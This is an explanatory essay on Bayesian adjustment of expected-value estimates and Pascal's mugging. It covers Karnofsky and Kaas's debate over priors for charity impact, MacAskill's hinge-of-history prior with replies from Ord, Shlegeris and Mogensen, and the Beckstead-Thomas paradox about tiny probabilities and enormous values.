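2. Someone estimates the value at X, with an error whose variance is s².
3. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's new mean is the average of 0 and X, weighted by 1/σ² and 1/s².
4. This average is Xσ²/(σ² + s²).

With σ = 1, an estimate of 10 becomes 9.9 if the error's standard deviation is 0.1, 5 if it is 1, and about 0.1 if it is 10.

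The same adjustment helps with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of many noisy estimates to be too high. If 100 charities are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking charity will seem about 2.5 units better than it is. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's post as an earlier proposed solution.

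### When larger claims count for less

For the mugging, the GiveWell post measures value in units of the prior's standard deviation, so σ is 1. It assumes that an estimate of X is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, which makes s equal to X. The formula then becomes X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. A threat to harm one person should therefore carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and far more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

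Donors often think they are being cautious if they allow a 99.99 percent chance that an estimate is worthless. But if the estimate is a trillion, the expected value is still 100 million under that assumption, compared with about one trillionth under the formula.

As the promised payoff grows, an offer's expected value shrinks under Karnofsky's prior, whereas it stays the same under Hanson's 1/N penalty. Karnofsky's formula does this without penalizing the number of lives at stake. X is an estimated expected value, so a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives counts as an estimate of 10 lives with almost no error, however large N is. Karnofsky would happily pay a dollar for such a chance but refuse a stranger who merely claimed to offer something better.

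The result depends heavily on the assumption that the error s grows with the claim X. If s stays fixed, the adjusted value rises in proportion to X. The adjusted value falls as X increases only if s grows faster than the square root of X.

The adjustment also depends on whether the error is proportional to the estimate, as Karnofsky assumes, or to the true value. *How much do you believe your results*, a forum post about interpreting experiments, calls it "not crazy" to guess that a measurement's error is proportional to the size of the effect being measured. On that assumption, an action worth 1 will almost never produce an estimate of 1,000, so such an estimate is strong evidence that the true value is large. With the same normal prior, the adjusted value is then about 31, and it grows roughly as the square root of the estimate. Karnofsky's assumption suits a mugger better, because a mugger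 can attach any number to a worthless offer.

Better evidence can move the adjusted value back up toward a large claim, but slowly. Karnofsky's follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, recommends examining a charity from many angles, since independent estimates are unlikely to contain the same mistakes. Suppose independent estimates each give a value of 1,000 with an error of 1,000. Ten estimates bring the adjusted value to only 0.01, a thousand bring it to 1, and a million bring it to 500.

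### What a log-normal prior changes

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. Being ten times better than usual is then as common as being ten times worse. Karnofsky wrote that his analysis extends to this case if one applies it to the logarithms, but this gives the median of the adjusted distribution. An agent that maximises expected value needs the mean, which is higher because the largest values pull it up.

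Suppose the prior has a median of 1, and let σ and s now be the standard deviations of the logarithms of the value and the error. The adjusted mean is then X^w × e^(ws²/2), where w = σ²/(σ² + s²). When σ and s are both 1, this is about 1.28 × √X.

| Claim X | Normal prior, error equal to X | Normal prior, error fixed at 1 | Log-normal prior, fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
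| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 500,000 | 1,300 |

With the log-normal prior and a fixed error, the adjusted value grows more slowly than the claim but has no upper limit. This is true even if the source is less reliable. If s is 3, a claim of a million has an adjusted value of about 6, but a claim of a googol has one of about 16 billion.

A fixed error in the logarithm means that the estimate is rarely wrong by more than a certain factor. This is reasonable for a study of mosquito nets but not for a mugger's claim, because he can say "a googol" as easily as "ten". If s instead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the claim, the adjusted value of very large claims settles at about 1.65, the mean of the prior, so the agent treats an enormous unsupported claim as if nobody had made it. Switching to a log-normal prior therefore doesn't have to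 help the mugger, as long as the agent takes his number to be almost uninformative.

### The 2013 exchange

Steven Kaas later replied to Karnofsky in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). He argued that the adjustment does not show that charities trying to prevent human extinction are a poor use of money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the risks of advanced AI, funded the reply.

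Kaas first illustrates what Karnofsky got right. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 50 percent chance of being worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and are otherwise worth nothing. An analysis puts their value at 100, but such analyses are right only half the time and otherwise give one of the three answers at random. The result makes a value of 100 four times as probable relative to the other two, so its contribution to the expected value rises from 1/50 to 4/50 of the contribution from a value of 1. The value of 1 still contributes more. But if the highest value were 10,000, with the same prior probability, it would have contributed more even before the analysis.

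The adjustment therefore reverses a ranking only if the prior probability of great success is small enough to offset its value. Kaas tests this on asteroids. He assumes that an impact large enough to cause extinction occurs once in a hundred million years, which gives a one-in-a-million chance per century. If there are about ten billion people and a $100 million programme can remove the risk for a century, it saves an expected 10,000 living people at $10,000 each. He estimates that international aid saves a life for $1,000, a tenth of the cost. But if preserving the future is worth ten times as much as saving everyone alive today, the two are about equal. If the future is worth a million times as much, aid is better only if the asteroid estimate has less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

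Karnofsky's normal prior can easily give a probability that low. In one of his charts, the prior is centred on 0 and the estimate on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the adjusted value is 5. The prior density at 10 is lower than at 0 by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the estimate practically rule each other out, and that an agent in this position should suspect its assumptions instead of settling on a number that neither supports. Another reader replied that the chart was only meant to show how the formula works.

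Kaas also warns against counting the prior twice. If analysts have already lowered their figures because high returns are rare, a donor with the same prior should accept the result as it stands. GiveWell later faced this problem with its own calculations. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell prefers to make sceptical adjustments to the inputs, because also penalising the final estimate would usually move that estimate further from what staff believe.

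Karnofsky replied that he agreed with Kaas's title and had never held that priors rule out opportunities of very high value. He thought only that a charity needs a better argument than saying the stakes are so large that "even a tiny chance would be enough".

A year later, Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that his prior is over the expected value a better-informed and more intelligent person would assign to an action, not over how well the action turns out. He gave the example of a naive investor who makes 100 investments. Several may produce enormous gains, but a better-informed person might still expect each of them to lose money. A normal prior over expected values therefore allows extreme outcomes.

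The 2014 essay also drops the reliance on normal distributions. An agent has several rough models of an action and gives less weight to the less certain ones. In one example, a charity claims that it can save 10^50 lives. The agent's best guess is a one-in-a-million chance of success, which gives 10^44 expected lives saved. But the agent is so unsure of this estimate that it spreads its probability about evenly over the orders of magnitude up to 10^49. When the agent combines such a vague estimate with even a modest prior about what donations usually achieve, the result stays close to the prior. Karnofsky argues that this also holds when both distributions give extreme values a substantial probability.

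The essay works with medians, because distributions of this kind produce unrealistically high means. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 10^44 and is otherwise worth 1, its median value is 1 but its mean is 10^38. Karnofsky says his conclusions also hold for means, but he does not construct an example. This leaves the mugging unsolved, because the agent still has to estimate the probability that a better-informed person would find the offer immensely valuable. If that probability doesn't fall at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger can get the agent to pay by promising enough.

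### How far experience reaches

Experience is a good guide to familiar actions, but it contains few cases that resemble the mugger's offer. Kaas points out that people mostly observe effects that are small enough to trace and occur within their own lifetimes. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can reasonably doubt that the first swan they see in the southern hemisphere will be black, but they can't put the chance at one in a million, because the two hemispheres may differ.

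Even without such differences, experience can't justify a probability much lower than one divided by the number of cases observed. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had taken a million actions, and none had been extraordinarily valuable, this would support a probability of about one in 10^17 that the next action would be. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, the probability of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is about one in 10^23. Probabilities below one in 10^17 come from the shape of the curve, which no record of ordinary actions determines.

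Karnofsky also draws on more relevant experience. He thinks that many past actions would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, and that few succeeded. This is a fair reason for scepticism, but Kaas doubts that it is strong enough. Ten projects that each had an estimated 10 percent chance of success would all fail about 35 percent of the time even if the estimates were accurate. Their failure would therefore lower the odds that such estimates are accurate by a factor of less than three, and fifty failures would lower them by a factor of about 200. A reduction that large would matter for a charity that was only slightly better than the alternatives, but not for one whose estimated value was a billion times higher.

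Karnofsky trusts his intuitions more than his formula, and he thinks people often lose accuracy when they try to write down a prior. In the GiveWell post, for instance, he says his scepticism about charity comes partly from finding more unwarranted optimism the longer he examines an estimate. This reliance on intuition makes his argument more useful as advice to donors than as a specification for a machine, which has no such intuitions. He also favours a stronger prior partly because it prevents the mugging. Kaas objects that probabilities should come from a model of the world, not from the decisions they lead to.

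### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Charitable impact seems to have heavy tails. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who points out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one case in hundreds of billions lies more than seven standard deviations above the median.

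The philosopher Toby Ord, founder of the charity-promoting group Giving What We Can, replied to the GiveWell post that a log-normal distribution is a useful approximation for health programmes in poor countries but not exact. Some programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution doesn't allow. Others save almost as much money as they cost, or more, so their benefit per dollar of net cost can be arbitrarily high.

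The width of the distribution matters as much as its shape. Another commenter, David Barry, considered a type of programme that a 2006 survey suggested could save a life for about $100, and assumed that this put it in the top 5 percent. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10. Barry thought this was a large part of why GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed about which charities to recommend.

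A wide spread of estimates doesn't prove that true values are equally spread out. Karnofsky suspected that errors explained much of the variation in the same survey. If true values and errors each have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the top one in a thousand estimates are at least 23,000 times the median, compared with 1,200 times for true values. Shulman's comparison is less open to this doubt because it draws on experiments and government statistics, but it only establishes differences by factors of hundreds, far short of a googol.

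The choice of distribution strongly affects how much an agent can learn. The table shows roughly how many bits of evidence an agent needs to reach even odds that an action has at least a given value. The normal prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the log-normal prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Under the power law, every action is worth at least 1, and the chance of a value above X is 1/X^1.5.

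| Value of at least | Normal | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| 1,000 | 720,000 bits | 10 bits | 15 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 7 × 10^11 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| A googol | 7 × 10^199 bits | 7,200 bits | 500 bits |

An agent with any of the three priors refuses a mugger whose words are only weak evidence, because the probability of a value above X falls faster than X rises. Kaas quotes Karnofsky as saying that the crucial question is whether the probability falls this fast. But the priors differ enormously in how much evidence it takes to change the agent's mind. The normal prior makes even a value of 1,000 practically unbelievable, while under the power law, believing in any stakes that physics suggests takes little more evidence than under the complexity penalty.

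Kaas uses the same power law to compare charities. He supposes that the worst saves 10 lives per million dollars, that good international aid saves 1,000, and that work against extinction is said to save 100,000. Under the power law, one charity in 1,000 reaches the aid figure and one in a million reaches the higher figure. Charities at the higher figure are therefore 1,000 times rarer, but they would also be 100 times as valuable, so work against extinction needs only ten times as much evidence, or about three bits, to have the same expected value as aid.

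The protection disappears if the tail is only slightly heavier. If the chance of a value above X is 1/X^α, the expected value is finite when α is above 1 and infinite when it is 1 or less. Kaas cites a suggestion that α is often close to 1 in real power laws. Experience can't settle which side of 1 it falls on, because even exact measurements of 100 charities would leave α uncertain by about 0.1, too much to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. If value has no upper limit, an agent that gives any probability to an α below 1 has an infinite expected value before anyone makes it an offer.

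Shulman also derived a "charity doomsday argument" from the thin-tailed priors. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, past work on tracking asteroids was immensely cost-effective. A normal or log-normal prior makes such cost-effectiveness almost impossible, so the argument concludes that humanity probably has no long future. This resembles the rejection of the dark-energy equations, but it starts from a premise about charities. Kaas reports Karnofsky's answer that every model fails in some cases, and that nobody had offered a better model with different implications. A power law with α at 1.5 is at least a candidate for such a model, since it lets us refuse the mugger without making great opportunities almost impossible.

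### Infinite payoffs

None of these priors covers a promise of infinite value. A distribution over finite numbers permanently rules out an infinite payoff, and adding even a tiny probability of one makes the expected value infinite. Karnofsky's formula can't correct this, because it divides infinity by infinity when X is infinite. Kaas mentions the problem only in passing, when he suggests that an agent willing to pay the mugger might later meet more plausible muggers in the form of infinite physics.

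Ord's health programmes have infinite cost-effectiveness because their finite benefit is divided by a net cost of zero. Subtracting costs from benefits instead gives a finite number, but it doesn't remove the infinity from an offer of infinitely many lives.

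## MacAskill's prior against living at the most influential time

Someone who wants to improve the distant future can spend money now or invest it for later generations to spend. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the choice depends heavily on whether people today have unusual influence over the future. To judge whether they do, he uses a prior much like Hanson's leverage penalty, but his readers have far more evidence to weigh against it than the mugger's listener does.

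MacAskill presented the argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He revised it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a chapter for a book in honour of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit had written that we live during "the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries.

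### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Investing includes recruiting more altruists as well as saving money. Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer living at a pivotal moment would not have been influential without some way of knowing that they could change the whole course of human history.

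The definition fits a donor's choice between spending now and investing to spend later. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries loses very little. Spending now therefore makes sense only if today's opportunities are much better than later ones.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He suggests reading "among the most influential" as in the top million. He describes two views that support the claim. On the first, new weapons and technologies have made human extinction unusually likely, and the danger will pass once people become wiser or spread to other planets. On the second, some technology, probably AI that surpasses human intelligence, will soon let whoever controls it fix the values that govern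 the rest of history.

### One in a million trillion

The prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, which makes the probability of being among the m most influential of n people m/n.

The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, that makes 10^16 people. If humanity settles 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, and each supports as many people as Earth, there will be a trillion trillion (10^24) people. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion (10^-18). With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million.

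The self-indication assumption, which MacAskill also accepts, does not raise these figures, because the claim he is testing already assumes a huge population.

An agent needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to move from a prior of one in 100 million to a credence of one in ten. MacAskill compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, which under reasonable assumptions has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. He doubts that the case for living at the hinge of history deserves more weight than one good trial, because it consists of informal arguments about future events, and few outside critics have examined those arguments closely.

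He also suspects that the arguments come from faulty reasoning. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, probably nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who seems to be at the most important moment in history should first suspect a mistake. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. Over 2,000 years ago, Li Si told the ruler of Qin that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages" to persuade him to conquer his rivals.

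MacAskill's 2019 post illustrates this with a prior of 1 in 100,000 that the present century is the most influential. Suppose people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of it, and people in one century out of a hundred would see equally convincing signs by mistake. The signs would then have a likelihood ratio of 100, which would raise the probability to about 1 in 1,000.

This limit applies to the mere impression of living at a decisive time. More specific evidence can exceed it. Li Si, for example, could not have pointed to weapons able to kill most of humanity. The more false alarms such evidence rules out, the more strongly it supports the claim that the present is decisive.

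### How far economic growth moves the prior

MacAskill thinks today's rate of economic growth is the strongest evidence that the present is special. Even at 2 percent a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be confined to a tiny part of a long history. He argues that anyone who thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of such fast growth should also think there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years.

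That is a much larger shift than his comparison with a randomised trial suggests. If ten billion people live in each century, 10,000 years contain 10^12 people. If the 10 percent is spread evenly over them, each person has a one in ten million chance of being in the top million. The prior was one in a million trillion, so the probability has risen by a factor of 100 billion. Raising it that much would take 23 independent trials with a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence here is one undisputed fact about growth and a modest opinion about what makes a time influential.

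MacAskill accepts that the shift should be massive. He objects that fast growth may be evidence that some century in the next few thousand years is the most influential, rather than this one, and that it makes long-term plans harder to carry out. In the 2019 post he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and called the range made-up and unstable. One critic found it suspicious to start from an astronomically small probability, revise it enormously and still trust the order of magnitude of the result.

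### Shlegeris on being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that most of the improbability comes from living so early, not from having influence. About 100 billion people have lived so far. In a history of a trillion trillion people, the chance of being one of the first 100 billion is 10^-13, which takes 43 bits of evidence to overcome. If the million most influential people are all among those first 100 billion, a random early person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them, which takes another 17 bits. Most of the improbability in Yudkowsky's 10^-68 calculation also comes from being an early human at all.

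By Shlegeris's rough estimate, a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. Living in the most influential century would therefore be only about ten times as surprising as living among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who needs extraordinary evidence to believe that we live in the most influential century should be almost as reluctant to believe that we live so early. Shlegeris thinks the surprise is a reason to doubt that the future is long, or that we are early humans rather than simulated ones, but not a reason to doubt that early humans have great influence.

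The 17 bits are enough only if the most influential people live early. If influence is unrelated to date, someone who knows they are early has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential people. If there is a 10 percent chance that those million are all among the first 100 billion people, that chance rises to one in a million. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely it is that influence is concentrated near the beginning of a long history. One can ask this without knowing one's own place in that history.

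Shlegeris finds this concentration plausible. A small early population could die out in a volcanic winter, whereas a civilisation spread over many galaxies could not lose everything at once. Civilisations may also have to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones destroy them, and if they succeed, they could then be safe for a very long time.

In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, Carl Shulman gave two reasons to expect earlier people to have more influence. One person's share of the world's resources shrinks as the population grows, and if humanity goes extinct early or its values become permanently fixed, later people have nothing left to decide. If the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 each year, it will almost certainly happen within a million years.

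MacAskill called these considerations powerful but not decisive. He suggested that nobody might be able to steer the distant future better than by chance until computers are the size of solar systems, in which case early people would have no influence despite their small numbers. He agreed that early generations deserve extra weight and thought it mattered little whether this weight belonged in the prior or came from evidence. But if it can come from evidence, then some informal reasoning about history has the enormous force that he denies to the arguments about extinction and AI.

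### Ord's prior

Toby Ord objected to the prior itself in the first comment on the post. He thought that a prior over a future with no known end should decline with time, especially for events that can happen only once. His calculation treats the hinge as an event, such as extinction or the permanent fixing of values, that rules out any later one:

1. In each period, the event has the same chance p of happening if it has not happened already. Nobody knows p.
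2. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after n periods without the event, its chance in the next period is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which favours values of p near 0 and 1 and gives 1/(2n + 2).
3. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. The chance that the event happens this century is therefore 1 in 2,002, or 1 in 4,002 with the Jeffreys prior.
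4. Ord would rather measure history in people than in years. He estimates that one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. The chance rises to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with the Jeffreys prior.

Ord thinks the available evidence easily raises these figures above 10 percent.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person would have a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The probabilities can also add up to less than 1. With three people, the rule gives the first a chance of 1/2, the second 1/2 × 1/3 and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, a total of 3/4, although one of them must be the most influential. The probabilities also depend on whether one starts counting at the origin of mammals, humans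 or industry.

Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to strength when the total population is known. He would use it when the length of the future is very uncertain, or when one occurrence prevents later ones. This restriction also deals with the missing quarter, the chance that the event does not happen during any of the three lifetimes. That chance makes sense for an extinction or a fixing of values, which may never happen, but not for a ranking, which always has someone at the top. Ord and MacAskill were also assigning probabilities to different claims. Ord's 5 percent is the probability that something decisive happens, not that anyone alive can affect it, though he thinks the first makes the second much less surprising.

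A more serious problem with Ord's prior is that it implies the hinge has almost certainly already happened. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 2,000 centuries passing without it is 1 in 2,001. Ord acknowledged that this counted against his prior and that MacAskill's did not have the same problem.

### The same evidence under both priors

The table uses an assumed likelihood ratio of 100 for the signs of a decisive century, as in MacAskill's estimate of false alarms. It applies this evidence, and the weaker evidence of a single trial, to his prior of 1 in 100,000 and to Ord's two priors from Laplace's rule. For the comparison, it treats a decisive event this century and living in the most influential century as the same claim.

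| Prior | Before the evidence | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 100 | Ratio needed to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100,000 centuries | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.1% | 11,000 |
| Early-weighted, counting centuries | 0.05% | 0.15% | 5% | 220 |
| Early-weighted, counting people | 5% | 14% | 84% | 2 |

Someone who uses Ord's prior and counts people instead of centuries should be fairly confident that this is the decisive century, while someone who uses MacAskill's prior would put the probability at one in 1,000 on the same evidence. Switching from centuries to people multiplies the prior by about 100 on its own, so the choice of unit matters at least as much as the choice between a uniform and a declining prior.

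Ord suggested that someone unsure which prior to use should mix them. With a 10 percent weight on his people-based prior and 90 percent on the uniform one, the combined prior is about 0.5 percent, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises it to about a third. Mixing appears to favour Ord heavily, because even a small weight on his prior has a large effect.

But the mixture should also be updated on the past. On the people-based clock, Ord's prior gave only about a 1 in 20 chance that no decisive event would have happened by now, while the uniform prior made that almost certain. Updating on the uneventful past therefore reduces the weight of Ord's prior from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. The combined chance for this century falls to about 0.03 percent, and the same evidence as before raises it only to about 3 percent. When a commenter proposed updating a mixture in this way, Ord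 agreed that it could lessen or eliminate the effect he had described.

Another participant preferred a mixture of simple patterns, some flat, some rising or falling and some with a single peak. After allowing for early people's greater ability to affect everything later, this person gave over 50 percent probability to the most influential moment being in the past and about 2 percent to its being in the next ten centuries. The implied probability for this century is near the top of MacAskill's range if most of the 2 percent belongs to this century, and near the bottom if it is spread evenly across all ten.

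### Averaging over short and long futures

In his post, MacAskill originally assumed that civilisation had a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, which gave an expected length of a million centuries. He took one divided by this average as the prior for a given century, then raised it tenfold to 1 in 100,000 because the latest centuries have less future to affect. William Kiely, a commenter, pointed out that one should calculate the prior for each possible length and then average those priors. If there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that there will be exactly 1,000, the chance that this is the most influential century from now on is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or about 10 percent. One divided by the average length gives only about 0.1 percent.

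Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022, published in *Analysis* in 2023) developed the same point against the later chapter. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live in the future. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

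MacAskill had already admitted the averaging error to Kiely, but replied that the worlds that matter to a donor who cares about the distant future are those with a huge population, and that his prior is correct within them. In March 2020 he edited the post to say this explicitly. The chapter likewise includes a long future in the claim it tests.

The reply makes the argument from the 13 orders of magnitude much weaker. But nearly all of the higher probability comes from worlds where humanity is about to end, and people there rank highly in influence only because hardly anyone comes after them. The reply does not make power over a trillion trillion people any more probable.

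Mogensen has a better objection to the new wording. If the claim to be tested includes humanity's survival, someone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. But Parfit meant that survival is uncertain and depends on what people do now. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected future population be astronomical, which allows for a large risk of extinction. Kiely had made a similar complaint, that people who fail to prevent extinction live in a world with a small population but may have had the power to make it a large one.

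MacAskill can answer that people who think we live at the hinge of history also think a long future is likely if people act wisely, so they must give the combined claim a substantial probability. This describes anyone who expects humanity to succeed, but not someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain though still preventable.

### Whether to spend now

In his chapter, MacAskill also argues, without relying on the prior, that people in the future will probably be more influential than we are, because influence has grown along with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, knew nothing of how long humanity might last, and would have done better to pass money on to us. Knowledge and influence have both kept growing since then.

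Mogensen notes that this makes us more influential than everyone before us, which is itself improbable under the self-sampling assumption. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. If the good people could do by investing had always risen as fast as the good they could do by spending, the historical trend would give no reason to prefer investing.

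Shlegeris adds that the prior counts against the investor too. An early donor whose fund grows 17,000-fold gains unusual power over the future by being early, and the prior implies that hardly anyone has such power. MacAskill avoids this by leaving investment out of his definition of influence, but a reason to doubt claims of extraordinary power should apply whether the power comes from spending or saving.

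Donors need to compare themselves only with people who could receive their money. MacAskill considers a claim restricted to the next 1,000 years, during which perhaps 100 billion people will live. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is 1 in 100,000, and the likelihood ratio needed to raise this to 10 percent falls from 10 million to about 11,000. He still thinks the evidence is too weak, because fast growth and life on a single planet will probably continue for the next few centuries. Likewise, progress in AI supports spending now only to the extent that it is more probable if the decisive period is now than if it is a century or two away.

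A donor can also accept the prior and still have reason to act, because large stakes can offset a low probability, as they did for the agent who paid the mugger without believing him. In his 2019 post, MacAskill allows that even a 0.1 percent chance of living at the hinge might justify a large effort on present dangers. In the comments, he favours having some people work on the near future while others prepare for a later hinge.

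## The charge of dogmatism and the theorems on unbounded value

Hanson, Schmidhuber and MacAskill all justify their priors without appealing to muggings, but none of their justifications covers every vast payoff. Karnofsky's appeal to experience does not cover the largest promised payoffs either. An agent could fill the gaps by adopting a prior that makes vast payoffs improbable only because it would otherwise behave absurdly. Critics call such a prior dogmatic, because it gives vast payoffs extremely low or zero probability before any evidence comes in.

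### Choosing a belief for its consequences

The obvious objection is that people should work out what the world is like before they decide what to do about it. A man who cannot afford an operation has a reason to wish his tumour were harmless, but he would be mistaken to believe it was harmless on those grounds. An agent that disbelieves the mugger because believing him would be expensive seems to make the same mistake.

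*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the argument runs from decisions to beliefs, but replies that all learning from experience may depend on an argument of this kind. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating all 2^100 sequences of 100 tosses as equally probable must still give tails an even chance on the last toss, because the two sequences that fit the evidence had the same prior. To expect heads, they need a prior that favours some sequences before the first toss. The usual choice is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The past success of simple hypotheses cannot justify the razor, since expecting that success to continue already relies on it. The post therefore defends the razor on practical grounds, because a decision-maker cannot do without it, and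 defends the dogmatic prior in the same way.

The author also doubts that probabilities mean much apart from decisions. The statistician Leonard Savage defined them through choices, so that someone thinks A more probable than B if they would rather stake a prize on A. On this account, an agent that gives an infinite payoff zero probability is only settling how it will act, not claiming that the payoff is inconceivable.

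One reader replied that many other biases would permit learning just as well. For example, a prior can favour simple hypotheses in general but also favour one contrived hypothesis, such as that this coin will land heads 99 times and tails ever after. Anyone who uses that prior will learn as well as other people do until the hundredth toss. Usefulness therefore gives little reason to prefer the razor to similar biases, and the author admitted to having no good answer. The dogmatic prior has the same difficulty. Priors that fall as 1/N, fall as 1/N³ or drop to zero above 10^50 lives can all protect an agent's money, but they require very different amounts of evidence before the agent will believe a true promise.

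The comparison with the razor has another flaw. An agent with no preference among hypotheses learns nothing, so it needs a prior something like the razor. An agent with a plain complexity prior already learns well. It gets into trouble only when it multiplies its probabilities by unbounded values, so it could change its values instead of its beliefs.

The post's harshest suggestion is to give infinite payoffs a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. Another reader preferred to let an agent ignore any probability below some small threshold, because the agent could still pursue an infinite payoff that turned out to be likely.

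### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The forum post responds to a result about how any agent should rank gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, introduce the result with a story about someone on their deathbed. God gives this person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with a probability of only 0.999. Each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person makes 50,000 trades in an hour and almost certainly dies that night.

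| Trades made | Years of life on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.90 | 9 × 10^99 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10^999 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 | 4.5 × 10^9,995 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 | 2 × 10^49,978 |

Each trade looks good, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such tickets has one of three unattractive features. A view is timid if it sometimes allows an agent to refuse a slight drop in probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. It is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is worth more than the sure payoff. It is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

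The proof generalises the story. Someone who is not timid can always find a prize large enough to justify a slightly lower probability. By repeating the trade, they can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive level. The probability cannot stall just above some level, because once it is close enough, one slight drop reaches that level and another goes below it. If each ticket is better than the one before it, then by transitivity the last is better than the first, which is recklessness.

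An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, because for any probability p, however small, there is a prize more than 1/p times as valuable as the sure payoff. Ordinary risk aversion does not change this. In the best-developed theory of risk attitudes, a cautious agent replaces p with a smaller weight, but the weight is still positive, so a large enough prize still outweighs the sure payoff. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero prevents recklessness but makes the agent timid in an odd way. With a threshold of 0.00001, the agent would give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, but practically nothing for a chance just below the threshold.

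Recklessness causes a further problem, even for agents that do not use expected value. A reckless agent can choose a prize x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats some sure payoff x₀, then a prize x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats a sure x₁, and so on. A gamble could then offer a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on without end. The gamble is at least as good as its 1/2^n chance of xₙ alone, which is already better than a sure xₙ₋₁. This holds for every n, so the gamble is better than every prize it can give, and the agent would trade whatever it won for another play.

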